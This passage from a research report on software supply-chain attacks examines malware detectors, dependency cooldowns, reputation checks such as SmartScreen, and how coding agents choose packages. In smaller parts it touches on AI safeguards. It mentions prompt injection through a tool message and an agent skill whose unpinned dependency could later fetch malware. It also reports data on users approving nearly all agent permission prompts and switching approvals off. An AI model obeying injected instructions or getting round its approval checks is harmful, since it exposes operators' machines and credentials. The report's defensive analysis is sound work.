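All these signals are available without reading the package's code, and the last three are far more informative than a low download count. If 1% of new packages are malicious and the ratio for install scripts also holds among new packages, then about 27% of new packages with an install script are malicious. As in the invented registry, a low download count adds almost no information once we know a package is new.

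The ratios for missing links and the classifier are probably too high for ordinary packages, because almost half of the legitimate packages in Zhou and colleagues' sample were popular, and popular packages tend to have fuller metadata than a hobbyist's first upload. Zhou and colleagues also warn that metadata would stop working as a signal as soon as attackers knew what detectors were looking for, since anyone can write a longer description or list more authors. Install scripts are harder for attackers to give up if their malware depends on them, but npm 12 no longer runs them by default, so attackers now have less reason to use them.

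Historical data can also make metadata look more useful than it is. *SourceBroken* (2026) examines SourceRank, a score meant to reflect a package's popularity and quality. Malicious and harmless PyPI packages had clearly different scores in historical data, but their scores overlapped heavily in real-world data, mainly because SourceRank was slow to reflect package removals. A score that drops after a registry removes a package may help identify malicious packages in historical data but give no warning while people can still install them. Download counts have a similar weakness, because a malicious package stops gaining downloads once the registry removes it.

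### Why the main comparison of detectors leaves rarity untested

Guo and colleagues tested 11 npm malware detectors, the broadest recent test of such tools. Most examine a package's code or behaviour, sometimes together with its metadata. The best, IntelGuard, gives a language model examples of known malware to compare with the code. It caught 93.8% of the malicious releases and flagged 108 of 7,288 harmless packages (1.5%), a likelihood ratio of about 63.

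IntelGuard had 98% precision in a test where nearly half of the packages were malicious. At a base rate of 1 malicious package in 1,000, its precision would be about 6%. Reading the code therefore does not remove the base-rate problem. The detector in the PyPI scan was much more precise at that base rate because its false-positive rate was about 17 times lower.

Some detectors also became less effective as malware changed. One trained on statistics about packages' files caught 87% of the malicious releases from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Malicious packages became simpler and looked more like harmless ones, so a likelihood ratio measured a few years ago may no longer be accurate.

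Guo and colleagues used only popular packages as the harmless examples in their comparison. They chose these because widely used code is unlikely to contain undiscovered malware, and because the packages' large code bases trigger more false alarms than randomly chosen packages do. This choice makes the labels more reliable, but the test can't show how often the tools wrongly flag harmless packages with few downloads, or how much a low download count would add to a code scan. A classifier that used download counts would do very well on this benchmark, because every harmless package in it has a high count, but it would flag nearly every package on the registry.

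## How much protection does waiting before using a new release give?

When an attacker takes over a trusted package, as in the axios attack, only the malicious release is new, so checks on the package's age and download count find nothing wrong. A cooldown refuses any release until it has been public for a set time. In 12 well-documented attacks of this kind, a one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a three-day cooldown would have kept out 40. Cooldowns block a smaller share of malicious releases across a wider range of packages, and waiting doesn't help if nobody finds the malware.

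### How a cooldown works

A project usually accepts a range of versions of each dependency, such as any 1.x release of axios, and the package manager installs the newest one in the range. With a seven-day cooldown, the package manager ignores releases less than seven days old and installs the newest of the rest. If somebody finds malware in a new release during those seven days, the registry usually deletes it before the project can install it.

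A cooldown can be useful even though newness is weak evidence that a release is malicious, because waiting delays a harmless release by only a few days. Montaruli and colleagues found malware in about 1 in 1,000 PyPI uploads, and the share is probably even lower among new releases of established packages.

### How long malicious releases stay online

In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which somebody used a maintainer's stolen account or publishing token to release malicious versions of existing packages. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than 2.5 days. The removal times come from security advisories and reports by the maintainers and registries.

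GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives more specific times for three of the attacks:

| Attack | Malicious releases counted | Time online |
|---|---|---|
| eslint-scope, 2018 | 1 | Under a day |
| ua-parser-js, 2021 | 3 | A few hours |
| coa and rc, 2021 | 9 | Under a day |
| ultralytics, 2024 | 2 | Under a day |
| @rspack/core, 2024 | 1 | Up to 2.5 days, or unknown |
| eslint-config-prettier, 2025 | 4 | Up to 2.5 days, or unknown |
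| nx, 2025 | 8 | Under a day |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | 2 | About 2 hours |
| @ctrl/tinycolor, 2025 (first Shai-Hulud worm) | 2 | Under a day |
| posthog-node, November 2025 (second Shai-Hulud worm) | 3 | Under a day |
| LiteLLM and Telnyx, 2026 | 4 | Under a day |
| axios, March 2026 | 2 | A few hours |

One of the five releases from @rspack/core and eslint-config-prettier has no known removal time. For 20 of the 41 releases, Santos-Grueiro could establish only the latest possible removal time, so some probably disappeared sooner than the table shows. The Shai-Hulud worms used stolen credentials to spread between packages, and the table includes only one package from each worm.

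A malicious release can do a lot of damage in two hours. The attacker who phished the maintainer of chalk and debug published malicious versions of those two packages and about a dozen others. Together, the packages had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious code redirected cryptocurrency payments in any web application that loaded it.

Without a cooldown, a project's exposure depends on when it updates. A bot that checks for updates once a day at a random time has about a 13% chance of checking during a three-hour attack. An agent that installs the package from scratch every hour is almost certain to get the malicious release, unless the project has a lock file that fixes the exact version.

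Attackers have hijacked many more packages since March 2026. *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a June attack on 32 packages that Red Hat publishes under its own name. In August a worm called ChainDrop infected more than 1,300 npm packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. In November attackers used compromised maintainer accounts to publish a malicious version of bee-js (Socket, *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2*, 2026).

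### What each length of wait would have stopped

Santos-Grueiro also examined a wider set of 4,229 malicious npm versions, drawn from every npm malware advisory from April 2023 to September 2026 that concerned a package with earlier clean releases, and counted each attack as over when the advisory appeared. According to Willison (2025), William Woodruff gave cooldowns their name in a November 2025 post, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. Woodruff looked at ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week.

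| Wait | Releases stopped in the 12 attacks | Share of the 4,229 npm versions | Woodruff's 10 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 of 41 (88%) | 76% | At most 8 |
| 3 days | 40 of 41 (98%) | 76–83% | At most 8 |
| 7 days | 40 of 41 (98%) | 83% | 8 |
| 14 days | 40 of 41 (98%) | 83–90% | 9 |

Santos-Grueiro gives results for the 12 attacks at waits of one and seven days. The other two rows follow from the 2.5-day maximum. In all four rows, the release with no known removal time counts as a miss. Each range for the 4,229 versions is bounded by the shares for the nearest waits that Santos-Grueiro measured.

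The wider set probably understates the protection, because advisories often appear after the registry has removed the release. Its percentages are also less precise than 4,229 versions would suggest, because the versions come from only 33 separate attacks and one large worm can shift the result by several percentage points.

Woodruff's result is lower partly because the ten attacks were more varied. They included the xz backdoor, which took about five weeks to discover and so must be the one that a 14-day wait would not have prevented. The 12 attacks all relied on stolen credentials, and with that kind of attack the real maintainer may soon notice a release that nobody on the project made.

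Waiting longer than three days would not have stopped any more of the 12 attacks. A longer wait helps in the wider set, where the share of malicious versions without an advisory fell from 17% after a week to 10% after a month. No single length is clearly best, but most of the benefit in both sets comes from the first day.

All these figures leave out undiscovered attacks, and some malware goes unnoticed for years. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. The campaign that Arghire describes had been running on npm for three years. A 14-day cooldown would have blocked these packages for only their first two weeks.

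Most of the 12 attacks also involved well-known packages, which many people watch. Malware in a package with 50 users could last much longer. The figures are therefore most relevant to agents that stick to popular dependencies, as most seem to.

### Which tools wait by default

Many package managers have added a cooldown since September 2025. Nesbitt lists npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun for JavaScript, pip, uv and Poetry for Python, and Bundler for Ruby, among others. Rust's package manager, Cargo, has an experimental one. The developers of Go and Composer (for PHP) are still discussing the idea, and Nesbitt found no discussion of it for the Java tools Maven and Gradle.

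Several tools apply a wait unless the user changes the settings:

| Tool | Default wait | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm, from version 11 | 1 day | Installs, if an older release will do |
| Dependabot | 3 days | Pull requests for routine updates |
| Renovate, with its "best practices" settings | 3 days | Updates to npm packages |
| Snyk | 21 days, which users cannot change | Automatic upgrade pull requests |
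| VS Code | 2 hours | Automatic updates of most extensions |

GitHub chose a three-day wait for Dependabot after reviewing 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and finding that registries had usually removed the malicious releases within hours.

By default, pnpm prefers releases that are at least a day old, but if the requested range has none, it installs a newer one anyway. It would therefore install a package that an attacker registered an hour ago under a name that a model had invented, or a malicious new release that the agent requested by its exact version number. Recent versions of pnpm refuse in both cases if the user sets the wait explicitly, so Santos-Grueiro recommends setting it.

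A bot's cooldown applies only to updates that the bot proposes. Dependabot's three-day wait has no effect on an agent that runs an install command itself, so the agent's package manager needs its own setting. These settings are easy to get wrong because their names vary (Nesbitt counts at least fourteen) and because some tools measure the wait in minutes and others in days.

The cooldown also needs to cover indirect dependencies. An average npm package relies on 79 others, according to earlier research that Guo and colleagues cite. An agent could pick a package that has not changed for years and still install a hijacked release of one of that package's dependencies. pnpm and Bundler apply their cooldowns to indirect dependencies, but not every tool does. Bundler does not apply the wait to versions already in the lock file, so a malicious release that got into the file earlier stays there.

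Most tools have a way to let an urgent security fix through. Dependabot's security updates skip the wait and also switch off any cooldown in pnpm or Yarn that would block the fix. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the wait if the installed version has a known vulnerability. Bundler users can set the cooldown to zero for one command, and npm and pnpm let users list exempt packages. Exempting a whole package also lets in a hijacked release of it, so exempting a single version is safer.

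A cooldown can also fail if the tool counts from the wrong date. For GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for building and testing software, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying code change rather than the date of the release. Code written 100 days ago but released yesterday would pass a seven-day cooldown.

### How projects have used Dependabot's cooldown

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) measured how many projects turned on Dependabot's cooldown feature while it was still optional. The researchers started with the 10,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars and kept the 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. They read every change to those configurations from July 2025, when the feature became generally available, to April 2026.

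In those ten months, 135 of the repositories (9.2%) adopted a cooldown. Adoption grew fastest in March and April 2026, around the time of the axios attack, though the study can't show that the attack caused the increase. No repository removed the cooldown permanently. Three Homebrew repositories removed it during an investigation into why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests, and later restored it.

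The researchers could identify a motive in 92 cases, and security was at least part of it in 83. In 43 cases the project was responding to a warning from a tool that checks configurations for security problems, such as zizmor.

A repository can set a separate cooldown for each source of dependencies, such as npm or GitHub Actions. Of the 244 cases with a general waiting period, 157 (64%) used seven days, and the rest ranged from 2 to 42 days. Seven days may be popular largely because zizmor warns by default about anything shorter. Fewer than 10% of the configurations set a different wait for major, minor or patch releases, and only five listed exempt packages. These included packages from the same organisation and cryptographic libraries that needed quick fixes.

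Adopters tended to be busier projects. They had twice as many contributors as the others and a median of 54 Dependabot pull requests during the study, compared with 19. Smaller projects were probably even less likely to turn the feature on, so GitHub's later three-day default should have reached far more projects than voluntary adoption did. Tanaka and colleagues studied only the settings, not whether a cooldown had kept any malware out.

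### Does waiting depend on other people getting hurt?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that a cooldown works only because other people install the release first. If the release contains malware, they are attacked and raise the alarm, and everyone who waited benefits. Paterson considers this unfair and doubts that cooldowns could work if everybody used them, since nobody would install the release first.

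In arguing for cooldowns, Woodruff relies on security companies, rather than victims, to detect malicious releases. A release is public during the wait, so the companies can scan it even if no project has installed it. The PyPI scan by Montaruli and colleagues shows that this is practical, since their detector checked almost 2,500 uploads a day. If everybody waited a week, scanners would still have the whole week to check each release.

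It is less clear how many attacks scanners would find on their own. Santos-Grueiro's data do not include who discovered each attack. GitHub credits "the community" with catching the chalk and debug releases, which could mean researchers, users or both. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out that the company's scanner, GuardDog, recognises malware only if it has a rule for the technique the attacker used. So malware that uses a new technique may go unnoticed until somebody runs it.

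The free-rider objection therefore seems partly right. If everyone waited, some attacks would probably be discovered later, but discovery would not stop, and fewer people would install the malware in the meantime. Projects also wait for different lengths of time, so some will continue to install releases early.

A registry could avoid the unfairness by making everyone wait. The Ruby package server gem.coop offers a version of its index that holds back every new release for 48 hours, but users must opt in to it. Linux distributions have long had a similar delay. Debian, for example, first puts an updated package in its "unstable" collection and usually moves it to "testing" 2 to 10 days later.

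### How much a cooldown delays security fixes

Waiting also carries a risk, because a release may fix a vulnerability that attackers can exploit in the meantime. Dependabot reduces this risk by exempting security updates from the wait, but the exemption works only if Dependabot identifies the release as containing a fix. Many projects receive fixes in ordinary updates.

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traced how fixes for 832 vulnerabilities in Java packages reached the projects that used them. In about 82% of the cases with complete dates, the fixed release came out before the vulnerability appeared in the National Vulnerability Database, the main US catalogue. Of 171 sampled pull requests and issues through which projects had adopted a fix, only 12 (7%) mentioned the vulnerability.

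A cooldown on routine updates would therefore delay many security fixes. How much this matters depends on how quickly the project would otherwise have updated. The last column assumes that a seven-day cooldown adds seven days to the median:

| Dependabot at the time | Median days from fixed release to adoption | With 7 more days |
|---|---|---|
| Routine version updates set up | 10.4 | 17.4 |
| Security updates only | 73.2 | No change, as these skip the wait |
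| No sign of Dependabot | 110.6 | 117.6 |

For projects with routine updates, a seven-day wait would make the median time to get a fix two-thirds longer, and a three-day wait would make it a little under a third longer. Even with a seven-day wait, these projects would get fixes far sooner than those that relied on security updates alone. A project worried about hijacked releases would do better to delay its routine updates than to turn them off.

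These comparisons are rough. Hasan and colleagues could date only 1,677 adoptions out of 44,450 cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable package, and only 142 of those were in projects with routine updates set up. Projects that configure Dependabot may also be better maintained in other ways, which would explain some of the difference in speed.

The extra days are most dangerous if attackers already know about the vulnerability. They may know about it even when the fix comes out before the catalogue entry, because 57% of the fixes had a public pull request, issue or other record that described or pointed to the problem. Anyone following the project could have learned about it that way.

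According to *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025), an attacker could also abuse the exemption for security fixes by publishing a malicious release and then reporting a vulnerability in the previous version, so that projects hurry to install the new one. The post gives no example of this happening, but it does suggest that an agent should not skip the wait just because a release's own notes call it a security fix.

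### What a cooldown can't catch

A cooldown delays a release but doesn't check its contents, so if nobody finds a problem before the wait ends, the package manager will install a malicious release. GitHub accepts that a cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. Ordinary programming mistakes can also stay hidden for years. Datadog gives the example of Spring4Shell, a serious flaw in a popular Java framework that was already present in published releases.

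insanitybit also argues that past attacks are a poor guide to how well cooldowns will work once they are common. Attackers had little reason to hide for a week when most targets updated within hours. If most targets wait, attackers may write malware that does nothing suspicious until the wait is over. This is a fair criticism of the 98% figure, which assumes that attackers would have behaved the same way. However, hiding for a week also gives scanners and maintainers a week to find the malware, which a two-hour attack does not.

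insanitybit would rather restrict what installed code can do. Many of these attacks worked because an install script could read credentials and send them over the internet. Running installs in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to either, would block that kind of theft whatever the age of the release. An agent can use both protections, and the sandbox would still help with malware that outlasts the wait.

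Another option is to check where a release came from. Some packages publish provenance, a signed record of how each release was built. An optional rule in pnpm refuses a release if it has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, this rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that a one-day cooldown would not have stopped, so the two together would have stopped all 41.

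That result probably overstates what the combination would achieve against attackers who expected it. Santos-Grueiro found that attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding evidence of their own. Some attackers also take over the build process, which then produces genuine provenance for the malicious release. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions from August 2026, all with valid provenance. A cooldown does not depend on such evidence, so it could still have helped if somebody found the malware before the cooldown ended.

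### What coding agents install without a cooldown

No published study appears to have tested cooldowns with coding agents. The closest, *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), examines a tool that instead steers agents toward the latest release. It addresses the concern that agents often use outdated versions from the model's training data. The tool checks each dependency an agent tries to add. If the requested version rules out the latest release, the tool blocks the change and gives the agent the version to use.

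The researchers gave 60 programming tasks to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and repeated each task three times. Without YUL, the agents requested an outdated version in 29% and 39% of the runs that used the expected dependency. The results varied greatly by source:

| Source of the dependency | Outdated, Claude Opus 5.5 | Outdated, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
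|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

The agents accepted the latest release in all 61 npm and PyPI runs, mostly because they used install commands that look up the newest one. All 12 attacks in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction were on those two registries. An agent that installs an affected package during such an attack is therefore likely to get the malicious release, and a cooldown in the package manager would change which release it gets. Singla and colleagues found that agents change dependency versions more often than human programmers do, which gives them more chances to pick up a bad release.

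With YUL, the agents switched to the latest release in 93% and 96% of the runs in which they had first chosen an outdated version. This helps against known vulnerabilities, but during an attack it would steer the agent towards the malicious release. YUL can also conflict with a strict cooldown. If an agent requests an exact version, YUL accepts only the latest, which the package manager will refuse if it is too new. A tool that recommended the newest release that is at least three days old would avoid both problems, though it would need an exemption for urgent fixes.

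In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek flagged YUL's message as a possible prompt injection, an attempt to plant instructions in the text a model is reading, because the message named versions newer than DeepSeek's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 did not flag it, probably because Claude Code instructs the model to treat such messages as coming from the user. A cooldown set in the package manager is less likely to have this problem, because it can select an older release without the model having to accept anything.

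A cooldown can also help with agent skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep in which a skill contained a harmless Python script that named a dependency without fixing its version. The attacker could later publish a malicious release of that dependency, and the Python tool uv would install it the next time the script ran. Nobody reviewing the skill beforehand could have found the malware, because it did not exist yet. A cooldown in uv would give others time to find the malicious release before the script used it. Fixing the exact version takes the author almost no effort and would keep the script from ever installing that release.

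## What do false alarms cost legitimate newcomers?

A cooldown delays a harmless release by a few days and then ends by itself. A rule that requires a minimum number of users can do far more harm, because a new program may take months to reach that number and one written for a single company may never reach it. Publishers lose people who see a warning and give up, so small projects stay small. Companies have to maintain lists of exceptions, users lose time, and an agent's operator may come back to find a task half done.

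### How a new Windows program earns trust

Windows is the longest-running case, with SmartScreen warning about unfamiliar downloads since 2011. According to Microsoft's current guidance for developers, SmartScreen considers the reputation of the exact file, identified by its hash, and of the certificate that signed it. For a new publisher, neither has a reputation yet, so the first users see a warning that the app is unrecognized. Microsoft gives no exact threshold for when the warnings stop, but says it can take "several weeks and hundreds of clean installs". Those installs have to come from people who continued past the warning.

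Each new version of an unsigned program has no reputation at first, whereas a signed release can benefit from its certificate's reputation. If reputation takes about four weeks to build, an unsigned program with monthly updates would trigger warnings nearly all the time.

From about 2013 to 2019, publishers could avoid SmartScreen warnings by buying an Extended Validation certificate, a costlier kind with stricter identity checks. Any file signed with one had a good reputation by default. That exemption has ended, according to text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep*, a blog post by an engineer who works on Microsoft Defender. DigiCert's *Why is my EV-signed application showing Microsoft Defender SmartScreen warnings?* confirms this, although DigiCert sells these certificates. The DigiCert page also says that a new release may have to build reputation again even if the publisher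 signs it.

There are cheaper options. Programs installed from the Microsoft Store never trigger the warning. Microsoft's own signing service is affordable for a small publisher at about $10 a month, but programs signed that way still need users to build a reputation.

Even a famous program can look unknown. text/plain describes a Microsoft employee who downloaded Adobe's Acrobat installer and saw a warning that it was uncommon and had no known publisher. Adobe had put different data into the signature area of each copy. The employee's computer had a strict setting that treats such files as unsigned, so SmartScreen could use only the file's hash, which was different for every download.

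### What developers complain about

In *SmartScreen false positives*, the developer abareplace (2026) complained on Microsoft's forum that users still saw the SmartScreen warning although the program had a valid signature, was clean on VirusTotal and was in the Microsoft Store. Microsoft had left a request for review open for weeks, then closed it without an explanation. Microsoft re-signs Store programs with its own certificate, which may be why the Store listing did not help the copy on the developer's website.

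Another developer, who had used the same certificate for the past year, replied that downloads had worked until a week earlier. A potential customer had concluded that the download was broken. For a company with fewer than 100 customers, the developer wrote, "this is devastating". Such a company can't get hundreds of installs of any one release, so it depends on its certificate's reputation. A third user suggested hiring 100 or more online workers to download the program and report it as safe.

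These complaints come from people who had the problem, so they don't show how common it is. But false warnings were frequent in 2011, when Microsoft's figures implied that between 30% and 75% of the downloads it warned about were harmless.

### The Defender rule and in-house software

The Windows rule mentioned at the start of the report blocks programs, rather than just warning about them, unless they are common enough, old enough or on a trusted list. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules deployment overview* gives the prevalence threshold as 1,000 machines, but Microsoft does not appear to have published the age threshold.

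A payroll program used by a company with 300 computers can't reach 1,000 machines. It has to be old enough to pass, get onto Microsoft's trusted list or rely on an exception. Each update probably resets its age and prevalence to zero.

Administrators can exempt a file or folder from this rule alone or from all rules of the same type. Microsoft warns that such exceptions can severely reduce protection, because exempt files run without being logged by the rule. A folder exception also covers anything added to the folder later. Coding agents often compile programs that exist on no other machine. Exempting the project folder would cover these programs, but it would also cover the downloaded code that package managers often put there.

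An exception for the company's signing certificate is narrower, but it works only if the company signs its in-house programs. Microsoft acknowledges that some of these rules work badly where unsigned in-house software is common. Allowing a certificate in Defender also reportedly doesn't stop SmartScreen's warning. A company can avoid that warning by listing its download server as part of its local network, so that Windows skips the reputation check for files from that server.

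Official security guides favour auditing over blocking for this rule. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must audit executable files from running* (2026) reproduces a US military standard that requires audit mode, in which Windows records what it would have blocked but lets it run, so a computer set to block fails the check. Tenable's *22.12 (L1) Ensure 'ASR*, a test based on a widely used industry benchmark, accepts either setting but recommends auditing because organisations may find blocking "too strict". Microsoft also offers a warning mode that lets the user lift the block for 24 hours at a time.

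### When is a block worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that the target is harmful, C the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless target, and L the loss from wrongly allowing a harmful one. Blocking costs (1 − p) × C on average, while allowing costs p × L. Blocking is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose an agent wants to install a new PyPI package. By the earlier rough estimate, 1.1% of new packages are malicious. The dollar figures below are invented. Wrongly blocking a safe package costs the agent's operator $10 in retries and attention. A malicious package wastes $50 of work in a throwaway sandbox without credentials. On a developer's machine with cloud credentials, it causes an average loss of $5,000, counting attacks that fail.

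| | Throwaway sandbox | Machine with credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong block (C) | $10 | $10 |
| Loss from a wrong approval (L) | $50 | $5,000 |
| Block if the probability of harm exceeds | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| Average cost of allowing this package | $0.55 | $55 |
| Average cost of blocking it | $9.89 | $9.89 |
| Cheaper choice | Allow | Block |

The package is equally likely to be malicious in both places, but blocking it is justified only on the machine with credentials. A stronger signal would justify blocking it in the sandbox too. For example, if the package also has an install script, the probability that it is malicious is about 27% by the earlier estimate, which is above both thresholds.

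The $10 covers only the operator's own costs. Suppose the block also costs the package's publisher $40 because a likely user goes elsewhere. C is then $50, and the threshold on the machine with credentials rises from 0.2% to about 1%, so blocking at a probability of 1.1% is barely worthwhile. Operators have no financial reason to count the publisher's $40, so they will tend to block too many newcomers. However, they may also ignore part of L, since a worm that steals one developer's credentials can infect other people's packages. It is unclear which omission matters more.

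### How many alarms there are and who gets them

Taylor and colleagues estimated SpellBound's warning rate at 0.1% on npm and 0.5% on PyPI. At those rates, a service whose agents install 100,000 packages a day would get 100 warnings a day if the packages came from npm, or 500 if they came from PyPI. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 8 or 42 hours of work a day. If five of the day's installs were malicious and SpellBound caught all five, the other 95 or 495 warnings would be false.

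False alarms affect packages very unevenly. A typical user would see a warning once in 1,000 npm downloads, and the names of popular packages never trigger one. But for the roughly 1% of npm packages that SpellBound flags directly, the warning would appear on every new install. False alarms can therefore seriously harm a few small projects even when the overall warning rate is low.

### What happens when people see too many warnings

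People who see many warnings often stop reading them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before most commands by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. The high approval rate is only weak evidence of carelessness, because nearly all the commands were probably harmless.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

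If a package check flagged 90% of malicious packages and people then refused 13.6% of those flagged, together they would stop about 12% of malicious packages. This estimate could be too pessimistic for warnings about new packages. The testers were not working on their own projects, the requests did not concern age or rarity, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. People might pay more attention to a rarer warning that gave a specific reason.

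Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn the protection off. Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had created rules that let shell commands run without approval, and almost all of these users had rules broad enough to permit practically any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals disabled. An operator who turns the protection off to stop false alarms about a few rare packages also loses the useful warnings.

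Automatic blocking avoids this problem but can stop the agent's work. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. After a wrong block, the agent usually needed one retry to find another way. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person, or the run ends if it is unattended. At a rate of 0.4%, a session would reach 20 wrong blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions.

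A rarity check could trigger such a limit much sooner, because its false alarms come in clusters. An agent setting up a project that uses a company's private packages might have three of them blocked in a row. The cost can then be much more than $10. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning. If a false alarm had stopped that agent at 10:15, nearly the whole night's work would have been lost.

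### What registry administrators will tolerate

Registries tolerate even fewer false alarms than users do. For *Bad Snakes*, Vu and colleagues (2023) interviewed PyPI administrators and tested several malware scanners. The administrators considered even a 0.01% false-positive rate unacceptable, but the scanners' rates were between 15% and 97%. Stricter settings reduced false alarms but made the scanners miss most malware. Some checks raised alerts more often on harmless packages than on malicious ones, so their alerts had a likelihood ratio below 1.

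The administrators were cautious because of the volume of releases. PyPI received about 20,000 releases a week at the time, so a false-positive rate of 1% would have meant 200 false alerts a week, and 15% would have meant 3,000. Newman, one of the researchers, took a slightly more lenient view than the administrators. He told Dark Reading that a useful scanner would need a false-positive rate of around 0.01%, or about two false alerts a week, even if it missed some malware. PyPI instead relied largely on outside researchers, who ran their own scanners and reported what they found.

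Newer scanners come much closer to that limit. *MalGuard* (2025) describes one that checked 64,348 PyPI packages over 39 days and flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious. Its false-positive rate was 0.05%, or between five and six false alarms a week. That is still about five times the rate Newman suggested. Of the 31 harmless packages it flagged, 25 were test demos that used functions common in malware, such as ones that fetch web pages or run commands. Many of these were probably first attempts at publishing a package.

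Newness alone could not meet such a standard. On the earlier estimate, about 9% of harmless PyPI uploads are new packages. A rule that flagged each one would produce about 1,800 false alerts among 20,000 weekly releases, roughly 900 times as many as a 0.01% rate would allow.

### Do agents keep rare packages rare?

If agents avoid packages that few people use, those packages may never gain enough users for agents to accept them. Suppose agents refuse any package with fewer than 1,000 users, and a good new package would otherwise gain 20 users a week and reach 1,000 in 50 weeks. If 80% of those users would have come through agents, the rule cuts its growth to four users a week, and it needs 250 weeks, or almost five years, to reach 1,000.

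An age rule does not have this effect, because a package gets older whether or not anyone installs it. Under a 30-day rule, every new package misses 30 days of installs by agents and can then compete normally. This is a strong reason to prefer age to prevalence when the two detect malware about equally well.

No published study appears to have measured whether agents' safety checks slow the growth of new packages. But researchers have found a related effect, that AI assistants work better with popular technology. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in nine languages. The best model solved 80% of the problems on the first attempt in Python, but only 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, which have far fewer users.

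The researchers also had coding assistants build applications with different frameworks, the sets of libraries that give a program its basic structure. They passed error messages back to the assistant until the application worked or they reached a limit. In one set of tasks, the assistants usually needed one or two rounds of correction with mainstream technology and often five to ten with niche or emerging technology. This difference gives developers a practical reason to choose the popular option, and their choices give later models more examples of it to learn from.

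Gu and colleagues measured how well the assistants performed, not whether developers changed what they used. They say it is still unclear how much AI adds to the advantages that popular technology already had. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the gap may be smaller with newer ones.

Other evidence suggests that AI agents do not always choose established products. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* examined which tools Anthropic's model Claude Fable picks for programming projects. In some categories it always chose the same product, such as Stripe for payments. But among JavaScript database tools, it preferred Drizzle to the older Prisma by 13 to 1. Amplifying sells its research to toolmakers who want their products chosen. Its tests also cover well-known products more than the packages with a few dozen users that a rarity check would block.

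Newcomers also face more competition. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites research in which Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. With more programs sharing about the same number of users, the average newcomer would take longer to reach any fixed prevalence threshold, even if it were as good as earlier ones.

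A project may also benefit less when agents use it than when people do. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that AI tools reduce direct contact between open-source maintainers and their users. A person who likes a small library may report a bug, recommend it or star it on GitHub. An agent that installs the same library may add only a download, so a check that relies on stars could still treat the library as obscure.

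Agents can also avoid packages by writing the code themselves. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests in real repositories, and custom code was the most common answer. In Amplifying's later study, custom code made up 21.4% of Fable's choices, compared with 11% two model generations earlier. A rarity check would probably lead agents to write even more of their own code, because writing a small function is often the easiest response to a blocked package. This avoids an attacker's package, but nobody else has used or reviewed the new code, and it may have bugs that the blocked package's users had already found.

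## How can an attacker look old or popular?

An attacker can meet a minimum age by waiting. Faking thousands of downloads takes about an hour, and GitHub stars cost as little as 10 cents each. Links from established projects and years of useful work are much harder to fake, but an attacker who takes over something people already trust gets its age, users and reputation at once. Rules about age and popularity therefore mainly deter attackers who are in a hurry or expect to make little from each attempt.

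### Dates that attackers can and can't choose

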